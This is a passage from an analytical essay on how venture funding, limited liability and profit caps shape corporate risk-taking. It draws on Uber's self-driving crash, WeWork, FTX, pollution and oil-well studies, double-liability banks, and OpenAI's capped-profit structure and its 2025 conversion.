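The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's self-driving division for an inadequate safety culture. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor.

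Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, and told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. This sped up development but removed a safeguard for people on the street. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car again, limited the speed to 25 miles an hour and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, updated software braked more than four seconds before the moment of impact and avoided the collision.

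Uber's decision to remove the second operator is much harder to trace to venture investors. The NTSB does not connect it to them, and they had already moved against the founder when Uber made the change in September and October 2017. Travis Kalanick had resigned as chief executive that June under pressure from Benchmark and other large shareholders, after scandals that included spying on regulators and ignoring complaints of sexual harassment. Benchmark sued him in August over his remaining power on the board.

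Benchmark's intervention is evidence that venture investors won't tolerate everything from a founder who delivers growth. But Benchmark said it had never sued a founder before, and some founders said afterwards that they would hesitate to take its money. It acted when Kalanick's conduct was threatening a stake worth several billion dollars. An investor protecting its stake may remove a reckless chief executive and still have no reason to examine safety decisions, such as how many people sit in a test car.

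Limited liability doesn't explain the shortcut either. Uber could easily afford to compensate one family, and FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* says it reportedly settled with Herzberg's. A more likely explanation is that nobody with authority was checking. Arizona had no process for reviewing the safety of such tests before they began, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the crash's contributing factors.

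### WeWork: an expensive failure

WeWork leased buildings and rented out desks and offices in them. Its founder, Adam Neumann, gained voting control, and the company paid for many things that had little to do with its business. It gave him $5.9 million in stock for the trademark to the word "We" and invested $13 million in a maker of artificial-wave pools. In 2016 and 2017 it paid more than $12 million in rent for buildings that its officers partly owned. By 2019 Neumann had taken out at least $700 million by selling shares and borrowing against his holdings.

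Broughman and Wansley see the investors' tolerance as a reward for a founder who was delivering rapid growth, and the early cash fits their theory well. But voting power also explains much of that tolerance. Before Neumann controlled the board, he tried to buy part of a building that leased space to WeWork. The directors objected to the conflict of interest, and the company bought the stake instead. Such deals went through only after he gained control.

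WeWork's downfall began when it tried to list its shares. The listing rules forced it to disclose Neumann's dealings, and the resulting scrutiny contributed to the offering's failure. Later investors and employees with shares lost heavily, though Benchmark still made hundreds of millions of dollars. Some people outside the company also lost money. Broughman and Wansley argue that WeWork used investors' money to undercut rival office providers and drive them out of business. When it went bankrupt in 2023, it also abandoned many of its leases. But landlords had chosen WeWork as a tenant and could have demanded deposits or guarantees, and its customers had benefited from cheap offices. WeWork's history is good evidence that venture investors will fund extravagance, but it provides little evidence about physical danger or catastrophe, because the harm from an office company's failure is mainly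 financial.

### FTX: nobody on the board

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, did far more harm to people who had not invested in it. Its venture backers, including the prestigious firm Sequoia, took no board seats. According to Broughman and Wansley, this left them unaware that the company was stealing billions of dollars from its customers. FTX did not keep customers' assets separate from its own or manage its conflicts of interest with Alameda, a hedge fund that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also co-founded. Bankman-Fried later admitted on television that he had not spent "any time or effort trying to manage risk on FTX."

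FTX's customers had contracts with the exchange, so they were not outsiders in the strict sense. But they believed it was holding their money safely, and they had no more chance than a stranger to negotiate over the risk. The bankruptcy managers later recovered enough, partly by selling FTX's shares in Anthropic, to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the collapse. By then, the cryptocurrency was worth much more.

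FTX's investors lost their stakes, and Sequoia apologized to its own limited partners, so the theft should not be treated as a gamble the investors had chosen. Nothing suggests that Bankman-Fried needed persuading to take risks. The older theory, in which an unwatched founder abuses other people's money, fits FTX at least as well as the newer one.

FTX shows how little effort a fund may put into monitoring a company when it can survive losing the whole investment. A board seat takes up a partner's time, and demanding one may lose the fund a popular deal. The fund weighs these drawbacks against its own possible loss, which in FTX's case was much smaller than what customers stood to lose. A director might have asked for accounts that FTX couldn't produce, but the investors had little reason to consider how much this would have helped the customers.

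### What carries over to AI developers

Uber's self-driving program is the closest comparison to a frontier AI company. An AI developer can also move faster by testing with less supervision or by shortening safety checks before a release. As in Tempe, such a decision can improve the company's prospects while endangering other people. This can happen without venture funding, since any owner who expects to profit from speed has the same incentive. Investors who closely monitor their own money also won't necessarily check whether the company is protecting the public.

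Broughman and Wansley's model applies better to young AI companies than to the largest ones. Suppose investors with preferred stock have put $50 billion into a developer worth $500 billion. The founder's shares would become worthless only if the company lost 90 percent of its value, so at the current price they behave much like ordinary shares and give the founder little extra reason to gamble. A founder who is already rich also gains less from the safety of an early share sale. Pollman points out in *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds now invest in startups at later stages, and that venture firms follow quite different strategies. A theory about early investors courting an unproven founder won't describe all of them, so the bargain may matter less for this reason too.

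The advice to let fires burn applies least well to frontier AI. PayPal could pay for fraud while it looked for a solution. Uber stopped its tests after one death, worked out what had gone wrong and changed its software. Both companies survived their mistakes and could learn from them. An AI developer that treated the risk of a catastrophe this way might not get a second chance, and its shareholders could not pay for the damage.

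## Polluters and oil drillers: how limited liability changes risk-taking

A judgment-proof company has too little reason to prevent a disaster. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, expected judgment-proof people and companies to take up dangerous activities too readily and then spend too little on safety.

### A good bet for the owners

Suppose a company worth $100 million is considering a project. The project has a 99 percent chance of earning $50 million and a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, for which a court would hold the company fully liable.

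| | If it succeeds (99%) | If it fails (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$50 million | −$100 million | +$48.5 million |
| Victims | 0 | −$9.9 billion | −$99 million |
| Society | +$50 million | −$10 billion | −$50.5 million |

The owners would accept any risk of failure below one in three, but the project is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below about one in 200.

The owners' shares work like the option that Black and Scholes described, so the owners lose nothing more once the harm passes $100 million. They therefore gain from concentrating harm in rare disasters. A design with a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm and one with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 billion both cost victims $10 million on average. But the owners lose an average of $10 million with the first design and only $100,000 with the second.

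Limited liability also weakens owners' incentive to buy safety measures. Halving the risk of failure in the original project would be worth about $50 million to society but only $750,000 to the owners, so they would not pay $1 million for a measure that did this.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives owners a stronger reason to be careful, because a careful company escapes liability. If courts treated the safety measure as part of due care, the owners would pay up to $1.25 million for it. They would still reject it at $5 million, even though it would be worth more than that to society.

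The owners also have little reason to insure. A premium equal to the expected cost of the harm would be $100 million, and 99 percent of it would cover damage the owners would never have to pay for. If the law made them buy the policy, they would lose $50.5 million on average, the same as society, and they would drop the project. However, Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions. A fully insured company whose premium never changes has less to lose from an accident than one with $100 million of its own at stake.

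### American factories after the Bestfoods ruling

A corporation can protect itself from the cost of a dangerous plant by putting the plant in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary can't cover the damage it does, the parent usually doesn't have to pay. In the United States, the Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency make polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites, even after the sites have closed. A clean-up costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt a subsidiary. The law did not make clear when the parent would then have to pay.

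Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others, it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*. It held that a parent that had not abused the corporate form would pay only if it had operated the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in regions that had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere.

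Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure the protection's effect. They compared the amounts of toxic chemicals that plants in the two groups of regions reported to the EPA from 1994 to 2003. Their main estimates compare plants with the same parent company and adjust for nationwide changes in the use of each chemical. They focused on releases to the ground, such as landfill waste, because Superfund mainly deals with contaminated land.

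In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution from the newly protected plants rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. The rise was about 17 percent for plants with publicly traded parent companies. A regional change in the economy or in attitudes to pollution would probably have affected plants without a parent company too, but their pollution did not rise. Pollution from chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as pollution from other chemicals.

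The newly protected plants polluted more because they spent less on preventing harm, as Shavell's prediction about care implies, not because they produced more. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, but the plants cut back by 15 to 17 percent on changes to equipment and production processes that reduce waste. They did not cut back on cheaper steps such as better record-keeping.

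The increase came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances, and from parents that were near financial distress or already had clean-up costs to pay. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay gained value when the share price became more volatile. This is the best evidence here that limited liability and convex pay can reinforce each other, although companies that pay executives this way may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution.

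Shareholders apparently valued the protection. In the days around the Supreme Court hearing, shares of parents with many affected plants did about 1 percent better than those of other parents. They did no better when the Court announced its decision. Akey and Appel suggest that investors had already inferred the outcome from the justices' questions at the hearing. This is plausible because the ruling was unanimous, but it is hard to check.

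A rise of 5 to 9 percent is far short of recklessness. Other laws still regulated how working plants handled their waste, and a parent whose subsidiary stayed solvent gained little from the ruling. The parents also had much more control than most investors do. They owned at least half the voting shares and could appoint the subsidiary's directors and approve its spending, whereas a venture fund with a fifth of a company must persuade others.

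### Texas makes drillers post bonds

A company has to plug an oil or gas well at the end of its life, or the well may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Many Texas operators were too small to afford this. Around 2000, a fifth of the state's operators had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year. An operator like that can go out of business and leave behind an orphan well, one with no owner the state can hold responsible.

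In June 2001, Texas passed a law to stop this. It required every operator to post a bond, a financial guarantee that the state can draw on if the operator doesn't clean up. An operator typically buys the bond from an insurer, which charges risky customers more and can refuse to sell to them. Operators had to comply when they next renewed their annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Since the state assigned the renewal months, operators couldn't choose when the rule would start to apply to them.

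Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened next. Many small operators left the industry that year, while the largest hardly reacted. The table shows the percentage of operators that left in each March-to-February year, using figures from the paper's online appendix.

| Operators by size | 2001, before the rule | 2002, as it took effect | 2003, after |
|---|---|---|---|
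| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

The small operators that stayed produced about 5 percent less once they had a bond. Others sold their leases, including good ones, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a short account of the study, notes that the small operators that left had the worst records.

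Departing companies left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule took full effect and about three a month afterward. Part of the drop came from fewer companies departing, but Boomhower also found that orphan wells per lease fell by about two-thirds, from 0.08 to 0.025. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent, and the improvement was among small operators.

Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The fall was 51 percent when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana to account for changes unrelated to the Texas law. This result is the least certain because he could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies. Blowouts may have become rarer for reasons unrelated to the bonds.

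The Texas evidence therefore also supports Shavell's other prediction, that companies unable to pay for harm take on too much dangerous activity. Some operators had been profitable only because they could leave the clean-up to the state. But the fact that operators left doesn't prove that the law worked well, because such rules can also exclude people with few assets whose activity is worthwhile (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*). The shift in Texas to larger companies with better records makes this less of a concern, though a careful small operator that couldn't get an affordable bond would have lost out.

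The bonds also covered only a small part of the cost. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Texas holds $565 million of bonds, about 1.5 percent of the projected $37.9 billion cost of plugging and cleaning up the state's wells. Mother Jones (2025) reported that regulators still counted more than 10,000 orphaned wells in Texas.

Companies can also get rid of the liability by selling the well. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a newer nationwide study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that wells with low revenue were especially likely to pass to companies with low revenue. The wells that were sold produced about as much as similar wells in later years, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. This suggests that some sales move a liability to a company that will never pay it, though a small company may also be better at running an old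 well cheaply.

### Banks whose shareholders could lose twice

The evidence from American banks is more relevant to ordinary investors because it concerns individual shareholders rather than parent companies. Before the 1930s, shareholders in most US banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who owned a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100 to the bank's depositors and other creditors. A few states gave shareholders in the banks they regulated ordinary limited liability instead.

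*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability were 29 percent more likely to get into serious trouble, which included closing, being bought by another bank or needing emergency capital. They were 20 percent more likely to close for good. The result held when the researchers used nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere, to account for local economic conditions.

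This comparison is useful because the second payment came only after a bank had failed. Unlike extra capital, it could not have kept the bank solvent, so any benefit had to come from changes in people's behavior. Managers and directors usually owned many shares, so the people making the loans had a good reason to avoid failure. Aldunate and colleagues also cite a study of New England by Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, which found that banks whose managers had less personal liability made riskier loans and lost more capital after the Panic of 1873.

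By contrast, Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, compared banks in New York and New Jersey and found no sign that double liability made them more cautious before the Depression, judging by their cash and capital. They suggest that depositors who expected shareholders to cover their losses watched their banks less closely, which offset the shareholders' greater caution. During the Depression, banks with limited liability lost deposits faster than those with double liability, by 2.75 percentage points every six months. Some of the additional failures that Aldunate and colleagues found may therefore have been caused more by frightened depositors than by bad loans.

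Anderson and colleagues' explanation would not apply to most outsiders. Depositors could watch a bank, demand more interest or withdraw their money. People living near a chemical plant or an orphan well have no deposit to withdraw, so paying them in full would not remove this kind of restraint on the company. Extra liability might therefore work better for them than it did for depositors.

Double liability had a serious practical weakness. Many shareholders received the bill during the Depression, when they were already short of money. Most had taken no part in running the banks and resented paying for other people's mistakes. After 1933, the country replaced the system with deposit insurance and closer government supervision.

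### Why shareholders have this protection

Without limited liability, strangers would find it hard to own a large company together. Suppose the law made every shareholder responsible for all of a company's debts. A pension fund with $100 billion could invest $1 million and end up owing $10 billion if the other shareholders couldn't pay. It would have to investigate their wealth as well as the company, and do so again whenever shares changed hands. A share would be worth more to a buyer with nothing to lose than to a rich one, so it would be hard to trade shares at a single price. Owning small stakes in many companies would also give an investor more ways to be ruined, instead of spreading the risk. Economists credit limited liability with solving these problems, and Akey and Appel note that many people also credit it with promoting economic growth.

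Limited liability also helps to fund useful risks. A company that develops a valuable technology usually keeps only part of the benefit, while its customers and later inventors get the rest. Suppose the project in the first example would also bring outsiders $100 million in benefits if it succeeded. It would then be worth an average of $48.5 million to society, but owners who had to insure against the full harm would still turn it down. Limited liability gets the project built, but at the victims' expense. A public subsidy could also get it built, while leaving the victims with a claim they could collect.

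In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that the usual defense of limited liability is weak when a company harms people who never agreed to deal with it. Unlike lenders, these people can't refuse the risk or charge for it, so limited liability amounts to an interest-free loan they are forced to make to the company.

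Hansmann and Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay for this kind of harm in proportion to their holdings. If the company in the example caused $10 billion of harm, it would pay $100 million and leave $9.9 billion unpaid. Someone with a thousandth of the shares would owe $9.9 million, whether or not the other shareholders could pay. So investors would not need to know how rich the others were, and the share price would fall if the company became more dangerous. Double liability is some evidence that investors would accept this. Anderson and colleagues record that in 1930 it applied to every national bank and to state banks in 34 states. Those banks still found shareholders, but each shareholder knew the most they could lose, which would not be true under the proposal.

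A harder problem is that shares in dangerous companies might end up with owners who couldn't pay damages, much as old wells pass to small operators. Venture capital funds are often such owners already. A fund that owned a fifth of the company would owe nearly $2 billion, far more than most funds have, and its limited partners could lose only what they had committed. Unless the law also made the limited partners liable for the rest, most funds, like the company itself, would be unable to pay victims in full.

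### From oil wells to AI developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites the environmental studies as strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and applies the idea to frontier AI. The studies show that owners respond to how much of the damage they may have to pay for, and that some spend less on safety when they would have to pay for less of it, but not how strong this effect would be at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In the Bestfoods study, the effect came mostly from companies with weak finances, and in Texas from very small ones. A valuable developer has more to lose, and could pay for most ordinary accidents in full.

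But a catastrophe could leave even the best-funded developer judgment-proof. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $20 trillion of damage, it could pay for only 2.5 percent of it, which is hardly better than the $100 million company in the example, which could pay for 1 percent of the harm it caused.

The harms from factories and wells were also familiar. Thousands of plants report their releases every year, and Texas can count its orphan wells. Insurers can use such records to tell careful operators from careless ones, and executives know roughly what they risk by cutting a safety budget. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A developer whose leaders believe such an event is impossible would not change its plans even if the law made them pay for all the damage. But a disaster large enough to endanger everyone would also threaten the owners' lives and their wealth outside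 the company. That gives them a reason for caution that a polluter with a distant landfill doesn't have.

None of this evidence comes from venture-backed companies. The factories with the largest increase in pollution belonged to public corporations, and many of the Texas drillers were tiny businesses. These cases support the claim that limited liability leaves outsiders to bear losses, but they don't show whether venture funds make companies take more risks or move faster.

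Limiting the owners' gains could also change their decision. In the first example, the owners risk an average loss of $1 million for an average gain of $49.5 million. If they could keep no more than $1 million of the profit, they would turn the project down, even with limited liability. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits, though its cap was far more generous.

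## OpenAI's cap on investor returns and its removal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes. They could earn a large return up to a limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

### The 2019 terms

OpenAI (2019) capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. The first investors included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, the advocate of blitzscaling, who also sat on the nonprofit's board.

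OpenAI LP had the same legal form as a venture fund, with the nonprofit as general partner and the investors and employees as limited partners. A venture fund's general partner usually takes a fifth of the profit, but the nonprofit would take nothing from a first-round investor's stake until that investor had received 100 times the amount invested, and everything after that.

The investors also signed documents saying that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company. Those directors could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts.

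The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, a later version of the for-profit company, warned investors more bluntly. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes its advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The agreement also let the company reinvest all its cash and never make a profit. On paper, this discretion limited investors more than the cap did. But investors presumably still expected a return, since they later bought stakes at prices that valued OpenAI at tens and then hundreds of billions of dollars.

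### What a cap does to an investor's choices

If *I* is the sum invested and *V* is what the stake would be worth without a cap, a first-round investor receives

min(*V*, 100 × *I*)

and the nonprofit receives any excess. For an investment of $10 million, the cap takes effect at $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time. If the stake is worth $50 million, the investor gets all of it. If it is worth $3 billion, the investor gets $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. A further rise to $10 billion brings the investor nothing.

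If the $10 million bought 1 percent of the company and later share issues cut this to half a percent, the stake would reach the $1 billion cap when the company was worth $200 billion. OpenAI's valuation passed that between October 2024, when it was $157 billion, and March 2026, when it was $852 billion. At the March 2026 valuation, the stake would be worth $4.26 billion without the cap. Under the cap, $3.26 billion of that would go to the nonprofit if the company paid it out.

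The cap makes an investor more cautious as the value of their stake approaches it. If a gamble would either multiply the company's value by ten or destroy it, an investor who cares only about the average payout would accept the following risks.

| Value of the stake today | Highest acceptable chance of ruin, no cap | Highest acceptable chance of ruin, $1 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 90% | 90% |
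| $100 million | 90% | 90% |
| $200 million | 90% | 80% |
| $500 million | 90% | 50% |
| $900 million | 90% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 90% | 0% |

An investor whose stake is worth more than the cap can lose the excess without being paid less. If the cap is $1 billion and the stake would be worth $3 billion without it, the company could give up two-thirds of its value to delay a dangerous product, and the investor would still collect $1 billion. This is the best safety argument for a cap, but it applies only to investors whose stakes have already grown past the cap.

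Limited liability makes the investor's payoff convex even well below the cap. Suppose a steady plan makes the stake worth $100 million for certain. A risky plan has an even chance of making the stake worth $700 million or of causing so much damage that the stake's share of the company's assets, minus debts and damages, is negative $500 million. The risky plan's outcomes also average $100 million, but the investor doesn't pay the $500 million and so expects $350 million. The cap has no effect here because neither result reaches $1 billion. It also doesn't help the people who suffer the damage, because any money above the cap goes to the nonprofit rather than to a fund for victims.

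The cap moved the reward for extreme success from investors to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In effect, the nonprofit held a call option on each stake with a strike price of 100 times the stake's cost. Its duty to humanity was supposed to keep it from gambling for the money, and most of its directors could not profit personally.

A 100x cap also costs an early investor fairly little. In the power law that Farina and colleagues fitted to startup returns, with 1,000x as the largest possible return, a 100x cap lowers the average from about 2.6x to 2.1x. A 6x cap lowers it to 1.3x, which would hardly compensate an early investor for the risk and the wait.

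### Lower caps, and reports of rising ones

OpenAI lowered the cap for later investors but has never published the details. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". The post also cites 2023 reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged.

At that rate, a 6x cap would become 37x after ten years. A company whose value grew by less than 20 percent a year would never catch up with the cap. However, the increase would give investors who had reached their caps a reason to wait, because each year they left their money in a valuable enough company would add 20 percent to what they could collect.

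Even with a fixed 6x cap, a new investor would accept large risks. If their stake is still worth what they paid for it, they would take the tenfold-or-nothing gamble with up to an 83 percent chance of losing everything, compared with 90 percent without a cap.

### November 2023: the board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

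When the board dismissed Altman, the venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and several investors pressed for his return. Reuters reported on November 20 that some were considering a lawsuit against the board. But they had signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns, so a claim that the directors had neglected their interests would have been hard to win.

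The staff had more power. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and the employees wrote that Microsoft had jobs for everyone else. The threat was credible because Microsoft had the computers and broad rights to use OpenAI's technology. A venture fund could have offered the staff money, but not a place to continue the same work the next week. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

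The investors therefore got the result they wanted without having a vote. The share sale may have helped by giving employees a financial reason to want the same result. An employee with $2 million of shares to sell could have lost nearly all of it if the company collapsed. But many employees were also loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little, and the letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

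The episode is good evidence that the nonprofit's legal control was weaker in practice than on paper, but much weaker evidence that financial interests took priority over a safety decision. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was part of the dispute, though the dispute does not seem to have been about a particular product or release.

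### Investors tie their money to a new structure

In the next two funding rounds, investors secured contractual leverage that they had lacked in 2023. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* says they reportedly gained the right to claw back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. Some of the leverage came from money they had not yet paid. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led the 2025 round, had said that a planned $40 billion would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

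These terms, which included a specific demand, a deadline and a penalty, are the most direct evidence in OpenAI's history that investors used money to change how the company was governed.

OpenAI (2024) presented the change as a benefit to the nonprofit, which would be better funded if the business succeeded. Under its December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. A PBC's directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science, with no power over the company beyond its shares.

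The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, objected to the nonprofit losing control. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting". The company still planned to remove the caps. In a letter quoted by Obsolete, Altman argued that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate.

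Altman's argument implies that if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, a high cap costs investors little and they have little reason to insist on removing it. The argument is stronger for the single-digit caps of later investors, which an ordinary success could reach. An investor who bought in at $157 billion with a 6x cap would reach the limit at a valuation of about $940 billion, or somewhat more after dilution.

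### What the nonprofit received

OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All now own ordinary stock that rises in proportion to the company's value, without a cap. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at $500 billion.

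*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares this with the nonprofit's earlier stake, which was reportedly about 2 percent plus all profits above the caps. The December 2024 plan would reportedly have given the nonprofit about $30 billion of shares, a stake of between 9 and 19 percent.

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If the old caps entitled investors and employees to $1 trillion in total, then, leaving aside its 2 percent, the nonprofit would have received everything above that amount. That claim would be worth less than its new 26 percent stake until the company's value reached about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, the old claim would be worth $9 trillion and the new stake $2.6 trillion. The $1 trillion is an assumption, because OpenAI has not disclosed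 the caps. But with any plausible total, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if it has the kind of success the cap was meant for.

A warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later, makes up some of the difference. The Foundation gets additional stock if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the amount grows with the price. The Not For Private Gain statement warns that this rewards the nonprofit for speed and might bias its decisions about releasing models. However, by OpenAI's description, the payment depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so steady growth of 16.6 percent a year would earn the same payment as a fast rise that stalled at the same final price. The warrant is worth more when the possible outcomes are more spread out, as any option is, but so was the nonprofit's old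 claim to profits above the caps.

The Foundation's tax filing gives some idea of what the warrant is worth. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report on the filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### A legal duty in place of a financial limit

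The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the conversion in return for conditions on safety. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and it must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

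A rule of this kind could protect the public better than a 100x cap, because it applies to every safety decision, whatever the company is worth. But it depends much more on the people who apply it, because it doesn't change what investors want, as a cap does. Shareholders still have every reason to want a profitable release, and it is up to the directors to disregard them.

Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, where they must consider shareholders' interests on matters other than safety. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. In principle, they could remove a director for taking the safety rule seriously, but the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

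Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. That overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman, though his reinstatement supports Weissman's point. By November 2026 the nonprofit's directors included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, which may make the board more willing to object.

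The same deal removed another limit on investors. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit can no longer do so on the old terms. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI has been verified, whichever comes first. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

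### Lawsuits and new owners

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 over its shift to a for-profit structure. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Snappr's *Musk v. Altman*. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the verdict. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026). In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its safeguards, a year after the state's attorney general accepted the conversion.

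OpenAI has since raised far more than it ever did under the caps. In March 2026 it completed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion, with most of the money coming from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If the whole round went into new shares at that valuation and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 to about 22 percent. In November, investors reportedly put in another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

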